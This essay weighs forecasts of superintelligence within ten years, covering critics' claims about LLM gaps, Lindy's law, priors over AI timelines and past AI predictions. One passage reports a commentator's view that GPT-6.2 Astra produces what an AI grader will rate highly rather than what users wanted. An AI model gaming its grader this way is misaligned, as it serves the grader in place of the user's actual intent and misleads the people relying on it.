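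Companies also already practise a slow kind of continual learning by training each new model on data about how people used the previous one. A company that does this every four months gets 30 rounds in ten years. It is unclear whether these rounds can add new concepts or only more practice with old ones. Byrnes thinks LLMs left to themselves could never invent useful concepts and train them into their own weights, but he warns readers not to conclude from his post alone that LLMs can't reach superintelligence.

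### Learning from few examples

Bouchard complains that LLMs need thousands of times more practice than people, which, if anything, understates the gap in pretraining. A person who hears or reads 30,000 words a day will have taken in about 220 million by the age of 20. A network that is trained on ten trillion words processes about 45,000 times as many.

Once a model is trained, its learning efficiency compares much better with a human's. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels of ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so on this test Astra did well on the measure that critics of scaling care about most. Pretraining is inefficient, but developers mostly do it once per model, and every copy then benefits.

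This inefficiency still matters where the data don't exist. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, calls it the most important problem in AI and tests how much current methods can learn from very little data. Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on about a thousand ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which took an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. It solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% of those in the harder ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that another small model, also trained from scratch, has since scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. The two results may not be comparable, since developers can greatly enlarge a small set of puzzles by generating artificial ones. Even so, transformers seem able to learn from less data than they are usually given, at least on coloured-grid puzzles like these.

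### Models of the physical world

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks text alone teaches a model too little about the world. He often compares an LLM with a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the child's eyes pass on about two megabytes a second, that adds up to about 10^14 bytes, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large LLM. Much of what the child learns from this data isn't in books, because nobody needs to write down that a cup falls when you push it off a table. LeCun wants to train networks on video instead, and have them predict an abstract description of what happens next rather than every pixel.

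The successes of 2026 are weak evidence for or against his view. ARC-AGI-3 requires an agent to build a model of its surroundings from raw observation, but those surroundings are tidy grids that change only when the agent acts. An AI that can prove theorems about fluid flow might still be unable to tell from a video that a jug is about to overflow.

How much this matters for superintelligence depends on how many cognitive tasks require physical intuition. Mechanical engineers and surgeons planning operations need it, while lawyers can mostly manage without it. If LLMs need something like LeCun's design, the forecast depends on a breakthrough. It would be one of the easier breakthroughs to imagine, though, because people are already working on it and there is plenty of video to train on.

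### Reliable abstraction

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that neural networks generalise unreliably, getting familiar cases right but failing when a detail changes. He proposes combining them with explicit symbols, like those used in algebra and computer programs. GPT-6 Astra did something like this on its own when it played ARC-AGI-3. It wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and made up a shorthand to keep track of them. In one game, its notes recorded the current level, the direction a hub was facing and the lengths of several moving parts.

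Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls this "extraordinarily vindicating". He has a point, but it does little to support the claim that LLMs can't scale. If symbolic models were what LLMs lacked, a company that had bet heavily on scaling now has a product that includes them to some degree. Marcus also notes that outsiders don't know how Astra works, so they can't tell whether this ability came from more training or from a new design.

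Marcus now sees the robustness of the ability as the key question, and he expects plenty of trouble on open-ended real-world tasks. At the end of 2024, he and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, made a bet about ten difficult tasks. In September 2026, Marcus knew of no AI that had managed any of them.

Astra's successor provides some evidence for his view. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted, a problem he had thought was in the past. He adds that the model is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user had in mind. If that is the cause, more training of the same kind could make the problem worse.

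### Ideas outside the training data

Byrnes thinks LLMs are very good at using concepts from their training data and bad at inventing new ones. He thinks the training data contain so many concepts that a model can do a lot just by recombining them. Mathematics is a good test of this claim, because mathematicians know fairly well which ideas already exist, and a computer can check whether a proof is right.

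In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Harvard and Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when a set of polynomial formulas can be reversed. Several independent mathematicians confirmed the counterexample, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Clever searching can sometimes find a counterexample, so this result alone doesn't show much about whether language models can come up with new concepts.

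A result from August is more interesting in this respect. Anthropic had asked an unreleased version of Claude about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The model didn't solve it, but it made significant progress on a related question. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea", which the result seemed to provide (*No, AI Didn't Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math*). According to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT saw it as a sign that AI can do interesting research as well as solve the problems people give it. Anthropic made a more modest claim, that such models can extend the reach of mathematicians' own ideas.

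Then two of the most famous open problems were solved. In September OpenAI's internal model produced the Navier–Stokes blow-up proof mentioned earlier. Scientific American reported that the company checked the proof in Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematics. In November Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the proof took up more than 250,000 pages and came with millions of lines of Lean code. Williams says others have since verified it independently, and thinks it might be the most important advance in mathematics in a century.

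This result shows that LLMs can do more than repeat what people have already written. Byrnes's narrower claim is harder to settle. The 250,000-page proof might contain a concept as fruitful as the matrix, or it might be a very long combination of known techniques. A mathematician reading 50 pages a day would need almost 14 years to finish it. Alpöge also worked on the proof with Claude, so it doesn't show what the model would have done alone.

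Byrnes also objected that an earlier mathematical system used Lean to check whether its attempts were correct, while human mathematicians made progress for thousands of years without any such tool. According to Faisal, the organisers of the ARC Prize take a similar view of AI in 2026. They think it can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally. Their next test, ARC-AGI-4, is about what they call the invention gap, and they hope to launch it in early 2027.

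AI may not need to close this gap to speed up its own development. One of Byrnes's commenters argues that machine learning, statistics and computer science already have well-developed concepts, and that applying them well can still produce plenty of improvements. That is a good argument for expecting SAR, but a weaker one for expecting superintelligence, which must also be better than the best people at inventing concepts.

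### Judging work that nobody can quickly check

A model can use Lean to check a proof immediately, but no comparable tool exists for a business strategy or a research plan. Researchers can test how well LLMs do without such a tool by asking them which of two research proposals is better and comparing their choices with those of experts.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) did this for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The study kept only the 92 pairs of proposals on which a researcher was confident and the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of these pairs. *TASTE* estimates that another human researcher would agree on 77%.

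Guessing would score 50%, and with only 92 pairs each model's score could easily be off by ten points, so even the best model may have done little better than chance. On the 74 pairs that compared answers to different research questions, Fable 5 scored 69%. If those 74 are part of the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right, which is much worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues suspect that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each proposal sticks to the question. Training might fix such a specific fault fairly easily.

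There is no clear sign that this skill rises with general ability. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of agents, yet both scored near chance here. The margins of error are too large to rank the models reliably.

The experts are not a very reliable standard. Before discussion, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time. A commenter on *TASTE* objects that the judges didn't have the resources to form a considered opinion. The test also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which projects would succeed.

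Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, avoid this problem by scoring actual results, and the results are much better for AI. They gave models and 24 human experts the same eight machine-learning problems. Each model or expert proposed experiments, a separate AI coder ran them, and the model or expert then decided what to try next. Jaffe and Sherburn compare the computing time that the best human attempt and the model each need to reach the same score:

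multiplier = (expert's computing time to reach the score) / (model's computing time to reach the score)

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts. Since December 2025 the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months.

The models' final scores rose much more slowly, doubling relative to the experts' scores about every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend, in how quickly models reach a good result, into the AI Futures Project's model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, though they call this substitution naive. Their results don't contradict *TASTE*, because they designed their tasks to give quick feedback, and a model can be excellent at learning from the last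 experiment but still poor at judging a plan before anyone has tried it.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) tests an earlier stage of research, the choice of what to work on. It compares more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the papers that research communities published in 2026. The models were fairly good at finding the directions that people were pursuing. They were worse at turning a direction into a concrete approach, and experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals less likely to succeed. The proposals with no human counterpart did worst in the experts' review, which counts against reading them as superhuman ideas that no human community shares.

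All of the alleged gaps are open to testing, though several of the best tests would be expensive or slow.

| Alleged gap | What would show that it has closed | Why nobody has settled it yet |
|---|---|---|
| Learning on the job | An LLM trained without linear algebra learns it from textbooks and then proves something new | Someone would have to filter the training data very thoroughly and pay for a new model that nobody could sell |
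| Few examples | A model trained on about 200 million words becomes as good as an expert in some profession | Companies can usually get better results by adding data |
| Physical world | A model watches a short video of an unfamiliar machine, predicts what each control does and plans a repair that works | Testers need real machines, and new ones each time |
| Reliable abstraction | A model scores the same when testers change the wording of a task or the software around the model | Companies soon train on any test they can see |
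| New ideas | Mathematicians or scientists adopt a concept that an AI invented without being asked for it | A concept can take years to prove useful |
| Judgement without quick feedback | Models pick out the projects that later succeed more often than experts do | Someone would have to fund the rejected projects too |

### From AI research to everything else

The AI Futures Project's forecast of TED-AI before 2028 assumes that, once SAR arrives, AI will need only months to become the best at nearly everything else. Tadepalli points out that people with later forecasts usually disagree with this assumption. Many could accept SAR in 2027 and still say that AI would then need data from other kinds of work, which would take time to collect. He finds their argument plausible but hasn't made up his mind.

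SAR might arrive in two ways. An AI company might prefer its AI researchers because they have excellent judgement, or because they run so many experiments that judgement hardly matters. The results from *TasteVal* and *TASTE* make the second seem more likely at present. Such an AI would be extremely good at improving anything that can be tested quickly, but its skills might not carry over to running a hospital, where it can't try ten thousand policies and keep the best.

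One reason to expect a short step is that human experts don't need much data either. A chief executive might see the results of only a few dozen very large decisions in a career. If SAR finds a way to learn as efficiently as people do, existing records and a little experience might be enough. AI can also learn from many places at once. If copies of one model helped to run 10,000 companies for a year, they would collect as much experience as 250 executives do in 40-year careers.

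But those companies would first have to trust an AI with decisions it hadn't yet learned to make well. More copies also wouldn't make the results arrive sooner. If a new pricing strategy takes a year to succeed or fail, 10,000 copies would learn a lot at the end of that year but very little before then. Simulations could help, as they do in training for office work, but a simulated customer can only be as realistic as its designer's knowledge of customers allows.

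How much this delays superintelligence depends on how many consecutive rounds of feedback AI needs. If SAR arrives at the end of 2027 and the slowest important skills need three rounds of a year each, TED-AI arrives at the end of 2030. With nine rounds, it arrives at the end of 2036, just inside the ten years. If SAR doesn't arrive until the end of 2031, there is time for only five rounds. Slow feedback is therefore a serious objection to a forecast of TED-AI in 2027, because even one year-long round would rule it out. It is a much weaker objection to a ten-year forecast, unless SAR comes late or AI remains a very inefficient learner in subjects that a computer can't grade.

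## Putting a date on a breakthrough nobody can describe

If LLM methods stop short of superintelligence, perhaps because they learn too slowly, then reaching it within ten years depends on a breakthrough. Forecasters can't name the year of a breakthrough that nobody can describe, but they can estimate its probability, much as seismologists estimate the chance of an earthquake without knowing which fault will slip. Forecasters base the estimate on how often comparable advances have occurred, or on how much research has been done without producing one.

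### Lindy's law

Alexander's estimate in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* comes from Lindy's law, a rule of thumb for guessing how much longer something will last when only its age is known. His companion essay, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, explains the rule with a geyser. Suppose a visitor reads on a sign that the geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago. An eruption within the next hour would be astonishing, because the visitor would have arrived at the very end of a huge gap. If the last eruption was ten minutes ago, another within the hour is quite likely. A visitor who knows nothing else about geysers should guess that the remaining wait is about as long as the time since the last eruption.

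To turn this into a formula, assume that the visitor arrives at a random point in the gap between two events. Let *a* be the years since the last event and *t* the years ahead. The next event comes within *t* years only if at least *a*/(*a* + *t*) of the gap is already over. Every fraction is equally likely, so

chance of the next event within *t* years = *t* / (*a* + *t*)

In 1969, the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott applied this reasoning to the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He gave it a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later.

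Alexander applies the rule to the advances that led to modern LLMs. The transformer dates from 2017, so *a* is 9. The chance of another advance that big reaches 25% after three years, since 3/(9 + 3) is a quarter, and 50% after nine. Modern deep learning dates from 2010, so *a* is 16, and the chance of an advance on that scale reaches 25% after a little over five years and 50% after 16. Alexander concludes that people who think AGI needs an idea of this size should still see a 25% chance of getting it within three to five years. Many people who think LLMs can reach AGI without such an idea expect it in about the same time.

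The table extends his calculation to ten years and to other landmarks on his list.

| Last comparable advance | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 83% |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 years | 16 months | 4 years | 71% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 53% |
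| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 38% |
| Multilayer perceptron (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 14% |

The answer depends almost entirely on which past advance the forecaster picks. The middle rows suit critics such as LeCun, who object to the transformer. But a critic who thinks superintelligence needs an advance as new as the first multilayer networks would get 14% from the same formula.

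An advance as big as the transformer might also be the wrong kind, such as one that revolutionises robotics but does nothing for an LLM's judgement. If half of such advances would supply what is missing, there is about a 26% chance that the next one will come within ten years and be of the right kind.

Under Gott's formula, with the transformer as the last comparable advance, there is a 10% chance of waiting more than 81 years for the next one. The average wait is infinite, so Alexander's nine years must be a median. Some versions of Lindy's law use an average instead. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), which is about how long signals from alien technology might last, uses a version in which expected remaining life is proportional to age and very long waits are rarer than under Gott's formula.

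### When the rule goes wrong

Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, attacks Gott for presenting the formula as universal. One of his examples is a woman turning 50, for whom the formula gives an even chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150. The formula fails here because we already know roughly how long people live. It also fails for a radioactive atom with a known decay rate, because an atom that has survived for 15 minutes is no closer to decaying than it was at the start.

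Caves returned to the subject in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008). Someone who knows only that a thing is under way can treat the present as equally likely to fall at any point in its life. Learning its age rules out all shorter lifetimes, and the chances of the longer ones depend on what the person believed beforehand. Gott's formula is right only for someone who began with no idea of the time scale.

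AI forecasters know a little more than the formula assumes, because research fields tend to take years or decades over big problems, not minutes or millennia. The formula therefore probably gives too much weight to both very short and very long waits. Alexander offers Lindy's law only as a default for people who treat AI as a black box, and he says he doesn't know what the distribution behind it would mean for AI. It is reasonable for that purpose, but a poor basis for choosing between a 40% and a 55% probability.

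### How many ideas are missing?

Suppose a forecaster does know the rate, and that advances as big as the transformer come at random but once every nine years on average. Ten years then bring *m* = 10/9, or about 1.11, of them on average. If superintelligence needs *k* of them, the chance of getting enough within ten years is

1 − *e*^(−*m*) × (1 + *m* + *m*²/2 + ...)

with *k* terms in the second bracket. For one missing idea this gives 67%, for two 31% and for three 10%.

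*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) covers the case where the rate is unknown. If *S* events have occurred in the *T* years since the first of them, it puts the chance of no event in the next *t* years at (1 + *t*/*T*)^(−*S*). With a single past event this is exactly Lindy's law, so Lindy's law is the constant-rate model for someone who has to guess the rate from one event.

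| Ideas still missing | Known rate of one every nine years | Unknown rate, one advance nine years ago |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 53% |
| 2 | 31% | 28% |
| 3 | 10% | 15% |
| 4 | 3% | 8% |

Uncertainty about the rate makes a single advance less likely, because the true rate may be slow, but makes four advances more likely, because it may be fast. The number of missing ideas has a much larger effect, since going from one to three cuts the chance by more than two-thirds in either column.

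Nobody knows how many ideas are missing. The six things that critics say LLMs lack, described in the previous section, might be separate problems or symptoms of one. Byrnes leans towards one, since he thinks the brain's learning algorithm would supply continual learning and nearly everything else. A forecaster who can't decide might assign a 40% chance to one missing idea, 30% to two and 30% to three, which makes the ten-year chance about 39%.

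Researchers could also pursue the ideas in parallel. If three teams work on separate problems, and each has a 67% chance of success within ten years, the chance that all three succeed is 30%, compared with 10% if the ideas had to come one after another. The 30% figure would be more plausible if the problems were independent and each had its own researchers and money.

Past breakthroughs are little help in dating the next one, because there are very few of them and nobody agrees on which to count. If deep learning and the transformer count as two advances in 16 years, Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives a 62% chance of another within ten years. Adding chatbots and reasoning models raises the chance to 86%. Starting in 1967 instead, and counting only the multilayer perceptron, deep learning and the transformer, gives 37%.

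Sevilla and Erdil's example is earthquakes in Chile of magnitude 8 or more. They put the chance of another within seven and a half years at 52% using only the last earthquake, 62% using the last three, and 56% using the last 14. These estimates are close partly because seismologists agree on what a magnitude of 8 is, whereas AI researchers have no such scale for ideas. Sevilla and Erdil also warn that their rule performs badly when the record is short and there are good reasons to expect a long wait. Many critics would say both are true of superintelligence.

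### Counting research effort instead of years

Years are a crude measure of search effort because many more people are searching now than in 2017. The number of peer-reviewed AI papers grew by about 11% a year in the two decades before 2019. If the number of researchers grows at that rate, they will do about three times as much work in the next ten years as in the nine years since the transformer. Using research effort instead of years in Lindy's law raises the chance of a breakthrough within ten years from 53% to 75%.

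Critics can answer that new ideas keep getting harder to find. If a year of one researcher's work in the next decade produces only a third as much progress as a year of work since 2017, the chance falls back to 50%. Alexander thinks a growing workforce usually offsets this difficulty, because fields attract more researchers as their problems get harder. He expects the growth to more than offset it in AI, since the field's workforce has grown so fast and AI has begun to help with the research.

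But most of those researchers are working on LLMs. The AI researcher Richard Sutton has said it is hard to get funding for fundamental research, and Bouchard thinks it is harder still for unusual ideas. If only a small and stagnant group is looking for a new design, the whole field's growth is weak evidence of how soon they will find it. Alexander would expect that group to grow quickly if LLMs stopped improving.

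The most careful forecast based on research effort is Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since learned only how much effort went into the field each year and that no one has built AGI. He then asks what probability this person should give to AGI by the end of 2036. He defines AGI as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human for no more money, which is a high bar, fairly close to TED-AI.

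The traditional tool for such questions is Laplace's rule of succession. After *n* failures and no successes, it puts the chance of success on the next try at 1/(*n* + 2). By the end of 2020, AGI research had failed for 64 years, so the chance for 2021 was 1/66, and the chance by the end of 2036 was 20%. But applied from the start of research, the rule gives AGI a 50% chance in the first year and a 91% chance in the first ten. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* explains that these high early estimates make the rule overestimate the chance of events that have never happened before.

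Davidson replaces the 50% with a much lower chance of success in the first year, 1/*N*. In the version he prefers, the chance after *n* years of failure is 1/(*N* + *n*). He chooses *N* by looking at several reference classes:

- He lists 11 ambitious technologies that serious research fields developed, which took a median of 75 years. Allowing for the failures that such a list leaves out, he gives AGI a 25% chance within 100 years, which makes *N* about 300.
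- Notable open conjectures in mathematics have had about a 1 in 170 chance of a solution in any given year.
- Technologies that transform work and society are so rare that he thinks the first-year chance should be below 1 in 130.

He considers these arguments weak and settles on a starting yearly chance of 1 in 300. After 64 years of failure, that chance has fallen only to 1 in 364, which adds up to about 4% by the end of 2036.

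That version counts each calendar year as one try. In a second version, Davidson counts each 1% increase in the total years researchers have worked on AI as a try, and every try has the same chance of producing AGI. This allows for ideas getting harder to find, because each further 1% takes more work than the last. A third version counts each 1% increase in the computing power of the largest training run.

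| What counts as a try | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate | High estimate if the search began in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research work | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

His overall estimate is 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. The later start date reflects the view that AGI was not a realistic goal until computers comparable to the brain became affordable. On that view, most of the failures since 1956 should carry little weight.

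The computing-power estimates are now out of date. Davidson's cautious scenario had the largest training run growing about 2,000-fold between 2020 and 2036. If it has grown fourfold a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues give, developers had passed that point by the start of 2026. Many of the tries he expected to take until 2036 have therefore already happened without producing AGI by his definition. But the next ten years will also bring many more tries than he assumed.

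Counting from the end of 2026, Davidson's central calendar-year version gives AGI less than a 3% chance within ten years, while Alexander's use of Lindy's law gives a 53% chance of another advance like the transformer. Davidson's figure is lower mainly because his isolated forecaster counts the transformer as part of 70 years of failure to build AGI, whereas Alexander counts it as a success and estimates when the next one will come. Davidson deliberately leaves out all evidence about how close AI is to AGI. He calls this a weakness of his method, and says that for some people the omitted evidence matters most. In 2021 he thought this evidence would lower the chance of AGI in the next few years, because the best systems were nowhere near it. In late 2026 the evidence would presumably raise that chance.

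A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a guide to the method, thinks the approach is useless because research has no clear "first try" with a sensible probability of success. Davidson defends the method by saying that the tries are only a convenient way to spread belief over time, and that other methods with similar inputs give similar results. For example, he tested versions in which AGI requires several independent achievements, while keeping the chance of AGI within the first 100 years fixed. Requiring two achievements raised the estimate for 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring 100 raised it to 6.9%. Requiring more achievements makes success in the early decades less likely, so more of the fixed chance falls later.

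This is compatible with the constant-rate calculation, even though extra ideas reduce the chance sharply there. Davidson varies the total number of achievements but doesn't assume how many of them researchers have already made, so his forecaster could have only one left to wait for. A critic who wants a low probability has to argue that several ideas are still missing, not just that AGI is complicated.

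A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* suggests a different method, based on counting the people who ask when AI will arrive. If their number grows exponentially until AI arrives, half of everyone who ever asks does so during the last doubling. A typical person asking should therefore expect to be one doubling away from AI. At 11% growth a year, that is less than seven years. But people could have made the same argument whenever interest in AI was growing in the past, and they would have been wrong.

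Davidson's method makes extreme scepticism look hard to defend. He argues that the failure to build AGI so far can't by itself justify a very low probability, because it lowers a small first-year chance only slightly. For Davidson's formula to give even Bouchard's ceiling of 1 in 5,000 for AGI by the end of 2034, a forecaster would have had to think in 1956 that AGI was as likely as not to take more than about 45,000 years. Bouchard would reply that the low number is based on the known faults of LLMs, not on a count of past failures. That's fair, but those faults are much weaker evidence against a design that nobody has seen yet than against LLMs.

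### From idea to superintelligence

If turning a new idea into a working superintelligence takes *d* years, someone has to have the idea within the first 10 − *d* years for the ten-year forecast to come true. The table applies Lindy's law to that shorter period.

| Years from idea to superintelligence | Needs an idea as big as the transformer | Needs an idea as big as deep learning |
|---|---|---|
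| 0 | 53% | 38% |
| 2 | 47% | 33% |
| 5 | 36% | 24% |
| 7 | 25% | 16% |

A delay of five years, the time from the transformer to ChatGPT, lowers the chances by about a third. If the delay is more than seven years, as Bouchard estimates, the chances fall to less than half but not close to zero.

Bouchard and Byrnes disagreed about how long a new design would take to get from obscurity to AGI. Byrnes pointed out that in 2018 LLMs were little more than a paper or two that almost nobody took seriously, and seven years later they could pass almost any written exam. He would start from even odds that a new design reaches AGI within seven years of obscurity. Bouchard answered that LLMs still weren't AGI after seven years, and that even people who expected them to get there soon were allowing another two to seven, for a total of nine to 14. He also pointed out that backpropagation, the standard way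 of adjusting a network's weights, was invented in 1970, 41 years before deep learning succeeded in 2011.

Each of them has picked an example that suits their argument. The recent one is probably the better guide, because much of the 41 years was spent waiting for fast enough computers, which companies now have. Some of their software, such as the tools for running a job on thousands of machines, would also work with a new design, though software written specifically for training LLMs might not.

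Byrnes expects the last stage before superintelligence to be extremely fast. He thinks LLMs became useful early because they imitate human writing, whereas a brain-like system would start out knowing nothing and have to work everything out, as AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself. Such a system would look unimpressive until nearly all of it worked, and by then superintelligence would be close. Byrnes guesses that going from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research, compared with millions in the *AI 2027* scenario.

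His evidence is the human brain. The cortex, which he considers the main source of human intelligence, repeats much the same unit about 100 million times, and the instructions for building the whole brain fit into a fairly small genome. He infers that the core of intelligence must be fairly simple, and guesses that a human-level system could learn everything from scratch on one gaming graphics card. But neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the cortex's layers do, and a simple algorithm can still take a very long time to find.

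A commenter on his essay expects a much more gradual arrival. The first version of a new design would presumably be inefficient, so some company would run it on a huge cluster more than a year before it could fit on a gaming card. Researchers would also combine it with LLMs, and its benefits would appear as a continuation of existing trends, or perhaps a bend in them. Even in chess and Go, programs took years to go from good amateur level to surpassing the best players.

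Byrnes doubts that a mixture would help. He thinks a person who automatically repeated what others had said in the same situation would understand less. Another commenter objects that evolution works in small steps, so each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful when it appeared. One reply is that the steam engine also developed through a series of cruder engines that all worked, yet a copy built piece by piece may not run at all until the last piece is in place.

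Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies are rarely unlocked suddenly by an idea that people could have had years earlier. His exceptions include wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. Because such cases are rare, gradual progress is more likely than the sudden breakthrough he describes, but not by enough to dismiss his view.

The disagreement affects how much forecasters can learn from watching the charts. If a new design arrives gradually, it will show up on them some years ahead. No rival to LLMs is on the charts now, which would then be a good reason to lower the chance for 2027 and 2028 but would hardly affect the chance for 2035. If Byrnes is right, there will be almost no warning, and the charts can't help forecasters predict even the next two years.

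### Adding the two routes together

The sum that came to 28% earlier is a simple case of a general formula for the two halves of the critics' dilemma. Let *w* be the probability that LLM methods are able to reach superintelligence at all. Let *s* be the chance that they do so within ten years if they can, and *b* the chance that a new design does so within ten years if they can't. Assuming that nobody deliberately slows development, the probability of superintelligence within ten years is

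*P* = *w* × *s* + (1 − *w*) × *b*

This is an average of the two routes, weighted by how likely each is to be the one that matters. The table shows it for an imaginary optimist and sceptic, who both accept a rate of one major idea every nine years. All inputs are illustrative.

| | Optimist | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| LLM methods can reach superintelligence (*w*) | 60% | 10% |
| They do so within ten years if they can (*s*) | 80% | 40% |
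| Ideas missing if they can't | One | Three |
| Years from the last idea to superintelligence | Two | Five |
| A new design does so within ten years (*b*) | 59% | 2% |
| Superintelligence within ten years (*P*) | 72% | 6% |

The optimist's estimate is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.59 ≈ 72%, and the sceptic's is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.02 ≈ 6%.

People who argue about superintelligence usually argue about the first row, but the sceptic's answer depends just as much on the breakthrough. If the sceptic adopts the optimist's view of LLMs and changes nothing else, *P* rises to 49%. If the sceptic keeps a low opinion of LLMs but accepts that one idea is missing and would take two years to develop, *P* rises to 57%. Someone can therefore agree with nearly everything critics say about LLMs and still think superintelligence is more likely than not within ten years.

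Smaller changes also raise the sceptic's estimate. With two missing ideas instead of three, it rises from 6% to 14%. If AI doubles the rate at which big ideas arrive, it rises to 13%, even with three missing. Whether AI can do that is uncertain, for the reasons given earlier. The two routes aren't independent, because both become more likely as LLMs get better at research.

The sceptic could get *P* below 1% by cutting *w* to 1% and assuming that four ideas are missing, which gives about 0.7%. The sceptic would then have to justify choosing four, and nobody knows how to count missing ideas in advance.

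## How earlier AI forecasts turned out

The optimist's 72% and the sceptic's 6% both rest on people's judgements about AI, so it matters how accurate such judgements have been. Researchers have published dates for human-level machines since the 1950s, and the early ones were far too soon. In the last few years, most forecasters have instead underestimated how fast AI would progress.

### The first predictions

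Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wrote some of the first AI programs, including one that proved theorems in logic. In a November 1957 talk, they made four predictions for the next ten years, two of which are in the table. Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, made a bolder prediction on his own in 1965. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, and the statistician I. J. Good were just as confident. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine", a concept very close to superintelligence, as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.

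| Forecaster and date | Prediction | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion" | 1967 | A computer first beat the champion in a match in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | 1967 | Arguably 1996, when a program proved the Robbins conjecture in algebra |
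| Simon, 1965 | Machines will be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do" | 1985 | Not yet |
| Good, 1965 | It is "more probable than not" that someone will build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century | 2000 | Not yet |
| Minsky, 1967 | Within a generation, researchers will have substantially solved "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence'" | About 1992 | Not by then |
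| Minsky in *Life* magazine, 1970 | A machine will match an ordinary person's general intelligence some time from 1973 to 1978 | 1978 | Not by then |

Minsky later disputed the *Life* quotation, but the 1967 prediction comes from his own book.

These researchers had seen programs solve algebra problems and play decent checkers, which are hard for people, and they assumed that what a child finds easy would be easy for machines too. They also had no measured trend to extend, and far too little computing power. The fastest computer of 1965 did about three million arithmetic operations a second. Cotra's central estimate for the human brain is 10^15, or about 300 million times as many. Closing that gap takes 28 doublings, which at one every two years would have taken until around 2021.

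In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists working in or near AI when machines would reach adult human intelligence. The median answer was 50 years, or 2022. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the period for the funder Open Philanthropy in 2016, concluded that people often exaggerate the hype of those years, and that few experts expected human-level AI soon after about 1973.

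A long list of missed dates is also weaker evidence than it looks. Until somebody builds human-level AI, every forecast of it that has come due will have failed, however well the forecaster reasoned and whether it is one year away or fifty. The list does show that brilliant experts can be confident and wrong by decades.

### Always twenty years away?

The best-known study of such predictions is Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They started from 257 statements about AI collected by the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation, and found 95 that gave a usable date for human-level AI. The earliest came from Alan Turing in 1950.

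In more than a third of these predictions, AI was 15 to 25 years away. Predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern as those still open. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts gave similar dates. They had expected experts to do badly, because expertise develops best where people quickly find out whether they were right. Someone who predicts AI in twenty years may wait a whole career for that feedback. They found no support for the popular theory that people tend to predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying.

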